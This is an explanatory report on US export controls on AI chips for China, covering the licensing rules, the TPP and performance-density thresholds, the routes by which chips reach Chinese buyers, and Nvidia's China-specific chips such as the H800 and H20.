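# US export controls on AI chips for China, and how the chips get through

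## What the controls are and why they exist

US export controls on AI chips require a government licence to ship the most powerful AI processors to China. They began in August 2022 with a handful of products, chiefly Nvidia's A100 and H100. They now cover comparable chips from any maker that relies on American technology, as well as the computers that contain them, the fast memory they use and much of the machinery for making them. Chinese companies have nonetheless continued to buy, rent and smuggle American-designed chips, by routes whose legal status under US law has changed over time.

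### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that multiplies large tables of numbers very quickly. Nearly all the work inside a large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of these multiplications, and an accelerator does thousands of them at once where an ordinary processor does a few. Many people call accelerators GPUs because Nvidia's grew out of graphics processors. AI developers use large numbers of them to do research, train new models and serve finished ones to customers, according to *AI Chip Users* by the research group Epoch AI.

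Training the most advanced AI models requires large fleets of chips. In 2025, US officials used 10^26 operations as a threshold for such models. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so one chip would need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to complete a training run of that size. Finishing in three months would take nearly 13,000 chips at peak speed, or more than 30,000 at a respectable 40% of peak.

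Those chips also have to work as one machine. A large model does not fit in the memory of a single chip, so developers spread the model and the training data across the cluster, and the chips exchange partial results at every step. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle. Thirty thousand chips scattered among hundreds of small buyers are therefore far less useful for training than the same number in one building, though they can still run finished models well.

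### Why the United States has a hold on supply

Few companies can design such chips, and fewer can make them. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power and Google and Amazon most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in selling chips to other companies, has a smaller share. All four are US firms. Nvidia and AMD have no factories for their accelerators, so they rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which relies on design software and production machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

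CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the United States and a few democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many inputs needed to make them. This concentration makes export controls a viable option, because a country with only a tenth of the market would mostly hurt its own companies by restricting exports. The description is now partly outdated, since Huawei sells its own AI chips in China, but China's factories lack the best tools. The Dutch government blocks exports of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that this should in principle keep China from making chips of the two most advanced generations.

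### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR sort goods into numbered categories and set out which destinations, users and uses require a licence for each. Exporting goods without a required licence is illegal. Advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them have each had their own category since October 2022.

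BIS can open or close a trade without changing the list of controlled goods, by changing how it reviews licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter may apply but should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" offers a real chance of approval. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The H200 still needs a licence.

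Some restrictions apply to specific customers. The Entity List names organisations that the US government believes act or may act against American security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. Huawei is the best-known entry. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parts of a firm and the subsidiaries that BIS has named (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025), and some Chinese firms have restructured to get around it.

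Other restrictions depend on the country. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) put countries under a US arms embargo, including China, in Country Group D:5. Since 2023 the chip rules have used D:5, plus Macau, to define the most restricted customers, including companies headquartered there that buy chips in other countries.

BIS can also restrict exports by writing to a single company instead of issuing a general rule. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) explained that in an "is informed" letter, BIS tells an exporter that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk of military use and need a licence from then on. BIS rarely sends these letters, but the chip controls started with them. According to Mayer Brown's *Changes to US Export Policy for Certain Advanced Computer Chips* (2022), Nvidia received its notice on 26 August 2022, with immediate effect, and AMD reported new restrictions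 on its MI250 chip. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

### How US law reaches a chip from Taiwan

H100 chips are fabricated in Taiwan and can reach a buyer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to some foreign-made goods because they were made using American technology. In 2020 BIS used the rule against a single company, Huawei, covering chips that any manufacturer made for it with US technology. In October 2022 BIS applied the same approach to a class of chips bound for China.

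The version for AI chips has two conditions, which BIS sets out in *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, and both must hold.

The first condition concerns how the chip was made. The chip must belong to a controlled category, and either it must be the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, or it must come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is such a product. One machine is enough, even if it is only used for testing or was built outside the US. Every leading chip plant uses American tools somewhere, so practically any advanced chip meets this condition, whoever designed it.

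The second concerns where the chip is going. The seller must have "knowledge" that it is destined for China or another listed country, or for a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the controls by deliberately not asking.

Selling a controlled chip made by TSMC to a Shanghai internet company requires the US government's permission, but selling the same chip to a German carmaker does not.

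This is a large claim of jurisdiction, and other governments have no obligation to enforce it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that Singapore did not want to serve as a conduit for evading them, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The rule works mainly because the companies in the supply chain need American technology and customers.

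### The stated purpose

BIS first justified the controls on military grounds. In its founding rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its citizens. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS put more weight on AI models, which could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. By December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS also warned of powerful cyberattacks and help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction.

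Most of the Chinese buyers are internet companies. BIS justifies restricting them by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the armed forces. If a civilian advance can pass freely to the military, an exporter cannot tell a harmless sale from a harmful one, so the controls have to apply to the chip itself. However, BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts the commercial recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they pose less of a threat.

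The other purpose is to maintain American leadership in technology. In the 2023 rule, BIS cited the 2018 statute, which treats that leadership as a requirement of national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, US actions have sought to sustain the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities.

Officials have used the same goal to justify selling more. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on the H200, it called the change necessary to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the announcement that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued similarly that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products, while bans give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The disagreement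 is over whether US leadership means a lead in computing power, which every chip sold to China narrows, or a lead in market share, which Huawei can reduce when US companies lose sales.

The two purposes also set different standards of success. A weapons laboratory can probably do a lot with a few thousand chips, so even a small leak could defeat the military aim. A national lead in AI depends on how many chips each country has in total, so it can survive much more leakage.

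### A short timeline

- August 2022: BIS tells Nvidia and AMD by letter that their top AI chips need a licence for China.
- October 2022: BIS issues general rules on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits and widens the set of restricted countries and customers.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
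- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
- November 2026: BIS restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that its officers would not enforce the rule, and it promised a replacement. The formal repeal came eighteen months later, as part of the November 2026 rule. The H200 opening took less time. The president announced it on 8 December 2025, with a 25% fee for the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. BIS changed its licensing policy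 on 15 January.

### Counting chips: the H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in power that a bare count of them means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Sales*, calculates it by taking a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, dividing by the H100's rate, and multiplying by the number of chips:

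H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak rate ÷ H100's peak rate)

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The measure uses chips' specifications on paper and leaves out memory and networking. The H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100 because it has the same peak arithmetic speed, even though its larger and faster memory makes it distinctly better at running big models.

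Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. Epoch AI also found that the stock was doubling about every seven months. If that pace held, the total has roughly tripled since. A shipment of 100,000 H100s is now a small share of the world's supply, though it would have been a notable one in 2023.

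### The routes into Chinese hands

Chinese users get American-designed chips, or the use of them, in six ways.

| Route | What happens | Status under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Designed-down chips | A US company sells a weaker version that falls under the limits | Legal until BIS changes the limits or demands a licence, as it did in 2023 and 2025 |
| Licensed sales | BIS approves the sale of a controlled chip | Legal; a narrow route until BIS began approving certain chips in August 2025 |
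| Stockpiles | A Chinese company buys before a restriction takes effect | Legal |
| Purchases abroad | A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips for use outside China | Legal at first; illegal without a licence since November 2023 |
| Rental abroad | A Chinese company uses chips in someone else's foreign data centre over a network | Broadly legal until November 2026; large-scale supply now needs a licence |
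| Smuggling | A buyer or middleman hides where the chips are going | Illegal throughout |

Announcing controls before they take effect gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. When companies asked for longer transition periods, BIS replied in the 2023 rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese users acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. It allowed 30 days before most of the new provisions took effect.

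Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad for so long because export law developed to control the movement of goods, and no chip crosses a border when a Chinese engineer logs in to a server in Malaysia. BIS now considers who will use the chips when it decides whether to allow shipments to a data centre. Operators that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence.

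Smuggling these chips is illegal only under US law. Chinese law does not forbid their resale, so dealers in China can trade them openly, in what is usually called a grey market. A chip's legal status can also change after it is sold. A server may be sold lawfully to a Malaysian data centre and become contraband months later, when someone ships it to China. Export officials call this diversion, and the original seller may not know about it.

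## How the rules decide which chips are restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes numerical limits rather than a list of banned AI chips, and exporters compare those limits with the figures on a chip's datasheet. A chip over the limits belongs to category 3A090 of the export regulations and needs a licence for China. A general-purpose computer that contains at least one such chip belongs to category 4A090 and needs a licence too. A commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with a single restricted chip, but BIS refused in its 2023 rule because the exemption would let sellers get around the chip limits by shipping the chips in computers.

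BIS set the first limits in October 2022 and rewrote them a year later. The two categories still define the restricted goods under the November 2026 rule on data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The October 2022 test

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This rate included traffic in both directions but not traffic to and from the chip's working memory.

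Both conditions make sense for training large models, but they also closely match Nvidia's A100, which has a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of 4,992, only 4% above the limit. BIS apparently treated the A100 as the weakest chip it wanted to restrict.

### Total processing performance

In 2023 BIS named the processing score "total processing performance", or TPP, and defined it more carefully:

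TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the greatest number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform in a second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic move in multiplying large tables of numbers. The industry counts this as two operations, hence the 2. Datasheets usually give the doubled figure already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length:

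A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and TPP adjusts for this by multiplying speed by bit length. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's scores differ between formats, the highest counts. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

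Nvidia also advertises a rate of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, twice the figure above. This rate depends on "sparsity", which means that half the numbers in a table are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them. BIS uses only the "dense" rate, which assumes the chip skips nothing. Multiplying the sparse rate by 8 gives an incorrect TPP of 31,664.

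The 2022 wording had a similar problem because it set the bit length by the longest input or output of an operation. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so reading the rule literally could have doubled their scores. Commenters also told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". Since 2023, only the inputs to the multiplication count toward the bit length.

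TPP is easy to check because the speed comes from the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so nobody has to test the chip. But TPP is a theoretical peak, and two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently in real work, depending on their memory, links and software.

### Why BIS dropped the transfer rate

The 2022 test was weak because it restricted only chips that met both conditions. A manufacturer could keep all of a chip's processing speed, slow its links to just below 600 gigabytes per second, and sell it to China without a licence. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800.

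Slower links between chips turned out to hinder training only modestly. Engineers can divide a training run so that the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while still calculating. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned of unrestricted chips with nearly the same training capability as restricted ones.

BIS removed the transfer rate from the test, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explained. If it had only lowered the 600 figure, manufacturers could have slowed the links again. In the same rule, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new legal text of 3A090 does not contain it. From 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were.

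The TPP limit left smaller chips unrestricted, so a buyer who could not get one chip with a TPP of 8,000 might buy two with 4,000 each. BIS therefore added a second measure to prevent what it called "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon, or die, in square millimetres. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and the H100's 814:

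A100: 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

H100: 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Dividing a chip into smaller ones lowers the TPP of each piece but leaves its density unchanged. Suppose a manufacturer cut the A100's design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the 2023 rule would still restrict it because its density would be 6.04. Four equal chips would be legal, because each would have a TPP of 1,248 and the density limits apply only from 1,600 upwards. A manufacturer would have to cut an H100 into ten equal chips to bring each one below 1,600.

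Density is a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Getting more calculations out of each square millimetre takes smaller transistors and better design, which usually also save electricity. A buyer can get the same total performance from many low-density chips as from a few high-density ones, but has to pay for more silicon, power and cabling.

The area includes only processing dies with "non-planar" transistors, the upright kind that all advanced factories now make. A designer therefore cannot lower a fast chip's density by packaging it with cheap silicon that has older, planar transistors.

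The Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two measures into an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 rule worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Tier | What the seller needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | A licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | A licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b | Advance notice to BIS |
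| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b | Advance notice to BIS |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | None | Nothing under 3A090 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | None | Nothing under 3A090 |
| Under 1,600 | Any | None | Nothing under 3A090 |

The A100 and H100 are in the upper tier on both measures. The performance density threshold of 5.92 is close to a TPP of 4,800 divided by the H100's die area in square millimeters.

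A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to stay under the limit of 1.6. Standard lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so a data-centre chip made from one modern die cannot reach that TPP without at least requiring notice.

Before the first shipment of lower-tier chips under a purchase order, the seller must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a licence. Sales to military customers don't qualify. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) described these chips as in a "gray zone". In 2024 BIS clarified that computers containing them need the same notice, according to its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*.

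The lower tier covers slightly adjusted versions of restricted chips. If Nvidia slowed the A100 by 4%, its TPP would fall to about 4,799 and its density to 5.81, just enough to leave the upper tier. Nvidia would still have to tell BIS about the sale, and BIS could object.

### Gaming cards

Graphics cards for video games use much the same arithmetic units as AI accelerators, and the density limits would have covered ordinary gaming cards. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4070, a mid-range card from 2023, has a TPP of about 1,870 and a density of about 6.3, which would have put it in the upper tier.

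BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 from category 3A090 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. More powerful consumer chips are in the category, but the 2023 rule let companies sell them to China after giving notice. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, performs about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is nearly 5,300.

The exemption depends partly on the use the manufacturer intended, but nothing physical prevents a buyer from filling a server with gaming cards. These cards have less memory and slower links than data-center chips, so they are poorly suited to training large models, but they can run smaller ones well. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have known that the boundary was rough, since it asked the public how to define these chips more precisely.

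### What the measures miss

The largest omission is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. It matters most when a model is generating text.

A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, occupies 70 gigabytes. If every token uses all the parameters, an H100, which can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, can write at most 48 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. At its peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, the H100 could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens per second, so in this example the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

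A chip with a tenth of the H100's processing speed and the same memory could serve that user just as quickly. Its TPP would be 1,583, low enough to avoid both tiers.

Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users together, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for everyone in the batch. Processing speed then matters more, as it does in conventional training, where the chip handles many tokens at once. TPP was therefore a reasonable measure for BIS's purpose in 2022. Since then, developers have come to rely on models that write out long chains of reasoning, and they train these models partly on text the models generate themselves. This has made memory bandwidth more important, and BIS included it in the separate limits it set in January 2026 for licensed sales.

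TPP also undervalues short numbers. The limit of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers or 1,200 trillion on 4-bit numbers. If a developer can move a model from 16 bits to 4 without spoiling its answers, a chip at the limit can do four times as many useful calculations. Developers have been moving steadily towards shorter numbers. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware controls by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a broader version of this point and urges the US government to track how Chinese laboratories use software to get more out of unrestricted chips, as well as which chips they own.

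Category 3A090 applies to each chip individually and sets no limit on how many a customer may connect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on someone being able to stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no means of doing it. The density limit makes combining them more expensive, which deters only buyers who mind the expense. However, in November 2026 BIS set a limit on the total for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s.

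The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered a technical remedy in its 2023 rule, which asked for proposals for products that work well in small groups but cannot form large clusters. Its example was a unit of up to 256 accelerators that communicate freely with each other but exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with the outside in at least one direction. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to identify the other members of their group. A customer could train small and medium-sized models on such a unit, but would struggle to join a hundred units to train a large model. BIS offered to consider exempting such products from the limits. This would have restored control over chip-to-chip communication, and it would have been much harder to get around than the 600-gigabyte limit unless someone found a way to disable the lock.

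### The control on high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies mounted right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them. Nearly all leading AI accelerators use it. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) restricted the stacks themselves in a new paragraph, 3A090.c. Companies had to comply by 31 December.

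The rules restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by its memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its density is close to 7. The limit covers practically all the HBM that AI chipmakers would want.

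This control does not make up for the absence of memory from TPP. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that 3A090.c excludes chips that already have HBM packaged with the processor. Those chips still face only the TPP and performance density tests. BIS therefore made it harder for Huawei and other Chinese companies to buy memory for their own accelerators, but an American accelerator with modest processing speed and excellent memory remained as legal to export as before.

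### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

BIS set the limit at 4,800, just below the TPP of a chip Nvidia had introduced in 2020. The H100 has more than three times that chip's TPP. Nvidia's later B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, seven and a half times the limit.

This was partly deliberate. Under older controls on computers, the government raised the limits as technology improved, so that rivals stayed a few generations behind. BIS was still doing this for whole computers in category 4A003, where the limit rose from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops" by October 2023. But for advanced chips, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had rejected this "sliding scale" in favour of the largest possible lead. With a fixed limit, the gap between the world's best chip and the best one China can buy freely grows with each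 generation.

But a fixed limit covers more ordinary products every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for exempting gaming chips, yet the exemption also has a fixed ceiling, and fast gaming cards now exceed it. The limit also becomes less useful as Chinese manufacturers improve. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000 by published estimates, so refusing to sell China a chip with a TPP of 5,000 achieves less than it did in 2022.

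BIS has tried scheduling increases in a chip limit. In January 2025 it told chip factories to presume that advanced chips were restricted unless they met one of several conditions, such as a low enough transistor count. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling was to be 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. BIS revised the presumptions for factories in November 2026. The main limits on TPP and performance density have never had such a schedule.

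Any limit BIS sets gives manufacturers a reason to design chips just below it, because Chinese customers want as much computing power as they can legally buy. Adjusting a chip is not difficult, since manufacturers routinely switch off part of a die or run it more slowly to make cheaper models. To sell an H100 to China without a licence or advance notice under the 2023 limits, Nvidia would have to cut its TPP by 85%, to just under 2,400, but could leave the memory and the links between chips at full speed.

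## Chips designed to fall just under the limits

In November 2023 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that about a quarter of the company's data-centre revenue came from countries under export controls, according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. Nvidia kept much of its Chinese business by modifying existing chips to fall just under the current limits and selling them without a licence.

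The table compares these versions with the A100 and H100. The figures are based on Nvidia's specifications and the die areas. Link speeds count traffic in both directions, and "none" means the card has no dedicated link and exchanges data through the server's ordinary expansion slots.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence needed for China since |
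|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | 2,039 | August 2022 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | 2,039 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | None | 864 | Under the 2023 limits |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | None | 300 | Under the 2023 limits |
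| RTX 4090D | 4,706 | 7.7 | None | 1,008 | Under the limit for gaming cards |

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that met both of two conditions, so Nvidia slowed the A100's NVLink (the connection between chips in the same server) from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip as the A800. It did not change the processing speed or the memory. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, so Nvidia had a replacement ready at about the time the rules came out.

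US officials had not expected this, according to *DeepSeek* (Allen 2025), a CSIS researcher's written testimony to Congress. They assumed that Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, a chip from 2017, and that a new chip designed to avoid one of the two conditions would take years to develop. Nvidia instead modified finished A100s, blowing microscopic fuses to slow their links. Manufacturers use such fuses to disable unwanted parts after manufacture, and they build spare parts into large chips so that they can sell the ones with defects.

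The H800 followed in March 2023. Nvidia cut the H100's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for physics simulations but hardly at all for AI. Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences at the time, and Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* relayed a link speed of about 300. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers who used the chips, gives the figure of 400. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also used the H800.

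NVLink typically joins the eight chips inside one server. Separate network cards join the servers to each other, and Nvidia did not have to slow those cards. An H800 cluster could therefore have the same network between servers as an H100 cluster, but with slower connections inside each server.

### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The best evidence of how much the slower links hinder training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took 2.788 million chip-hours, most of them in a main run of less than two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This widely quoted figure excludes the cost of earlier research and test runs.

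V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Many of its layers contain 256 "experts", or blocks of parameters, and the model sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, so data has to move between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers and found that moving the data took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had done one and then the other, they would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

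DeepSeek's engineers hid most of the delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe, which has each chip calculate on one batch of data while another batch is in transit. They also avoided tensor parallelism, in which several chips share a single multiplication and constantly swap partial results, because Zhao and colleagues considered it inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. They changed the model too, so that each token could go to experts in at most four servers. The data then crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips inside.

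That last trick works because NVLink, even after the cut, was still much faster than the network between servers. In practice NVLink carried about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction, against 40 to 50 for each chip's network card. The network is therefore the tighter bottleneck in a large cluster of this kind, and Nvidia had not had to slow it down under the 2022 limits.

With these workarounds, 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, or about 15%, handled communication instead of calculation during training. An H100 cluster would also have needed some units for communication, so the loss due to the slower links alone was smaller. The workarounds also took engineering time that an American laboratory could have used for other work.

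DeepSeek may have been limited more by the number of chips it had than by their speed. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over two thousand, citing "policy and regulatory constraints".

Some Americans suspected that DeepSeek had really used smuggled H100s. Allen thought DeepSeek's account of V3 was plausible, since many of the company's techniques are ideal for chips with slow links, but he cautioned that this did not show what other chips it owned. The consultancy SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s.

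### The H20, L20 and L2

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the licence requirement. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the new rules as a signal to chip developers that designing chips for China wasn't worthwhile, because later rules would restrict those chips too.

About three weeks after BIS announced the rules, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips and would start mass production within a month.

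Each of the three fits under a different part of the limits. The H20 uses the H100's die with most of its processing speed removed. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368. The density limit for chips below 2,400 TPP is 3.2, and the H20's density is 2.91. At 2,400 the limit drops to 1.6, so Nvidia would have had to notify BIS of sales.

The L20 uses the same 609-square-millimetre die as Nvidia's fastest gaming cards of the time. Its TPP of 1,912 is somewhat below the limit, but its density of 3.14 is only 2% below. The L2's density of about 5.2 is far over the limit, but its TPP of 1,544 is below 1,600, where the density limits begin. Nvidia could sell all three chips to China without even giving notice.

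The L20 and L2 have ordinary graphics memory and no NVLink, so they suit small and medium-sized models. Chinese companies wanted the H20 instead.

### Why the H20 was weak at training and good at running models

Nvidia cut the H100's processing speed by 85% to make the H20. It kept NVLink at the full 900 gigabytes per second, and increased memory capacity from 80 to 96 gigabytes and memory bandwidth from 3,350 to 4,000 gigabytes per second.

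Conventional training depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. To match the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a company would need about 13,700 H20s. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 paper by the Washington think tank IFP, gives a price of roughly $12,000 per H20. At that price, the chips alone would cost over $160 million, and the buyer would also need servers, power and networking for them.

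Generating text depends more on memory bandwidth. With a 70-gigabyte model, the H100 can generate at most 48 tokens a second for one user, and the H20 at most 57. This is the roughly 20% advantage that Patel and colleagues reported, and it almost exactly equals the difference in memory bandwidth between the two chips.

The H20 is faster than the H100 only for small batches, when memory is the bottleneck. When an operator serves many users of this model together, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, while the H100 reaches its limit at nearly 300.

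Long conversations again favor chips with fast memory, such as the H20. A model stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, called the KV cache, and rereads them for each new token. Every user has a separate cache, so serving more users at once does not reduce the reading needed for each user, and Zhao and colleagues identify memory access as the main bottleneck in this step. The H20 was therefore well suited to the long chains of reasoning that became common from late 2024, but poor at taking in long prompts, where the chip processes many tokens at once.

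The H20 also became useful for training reasoning models, because it could generate the huge numbers of attempted answers this training requires. Developers pick out the good answers and reward them.

### How many H20s reached China

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so that implies nearly 1.5 million chips. Dividing $18 billion by IFP's price gives the same number.

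Nvidia's sales in China came to just over $17 billion in the 2025 financial year, mostly from the H20, according to *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Financial Times.

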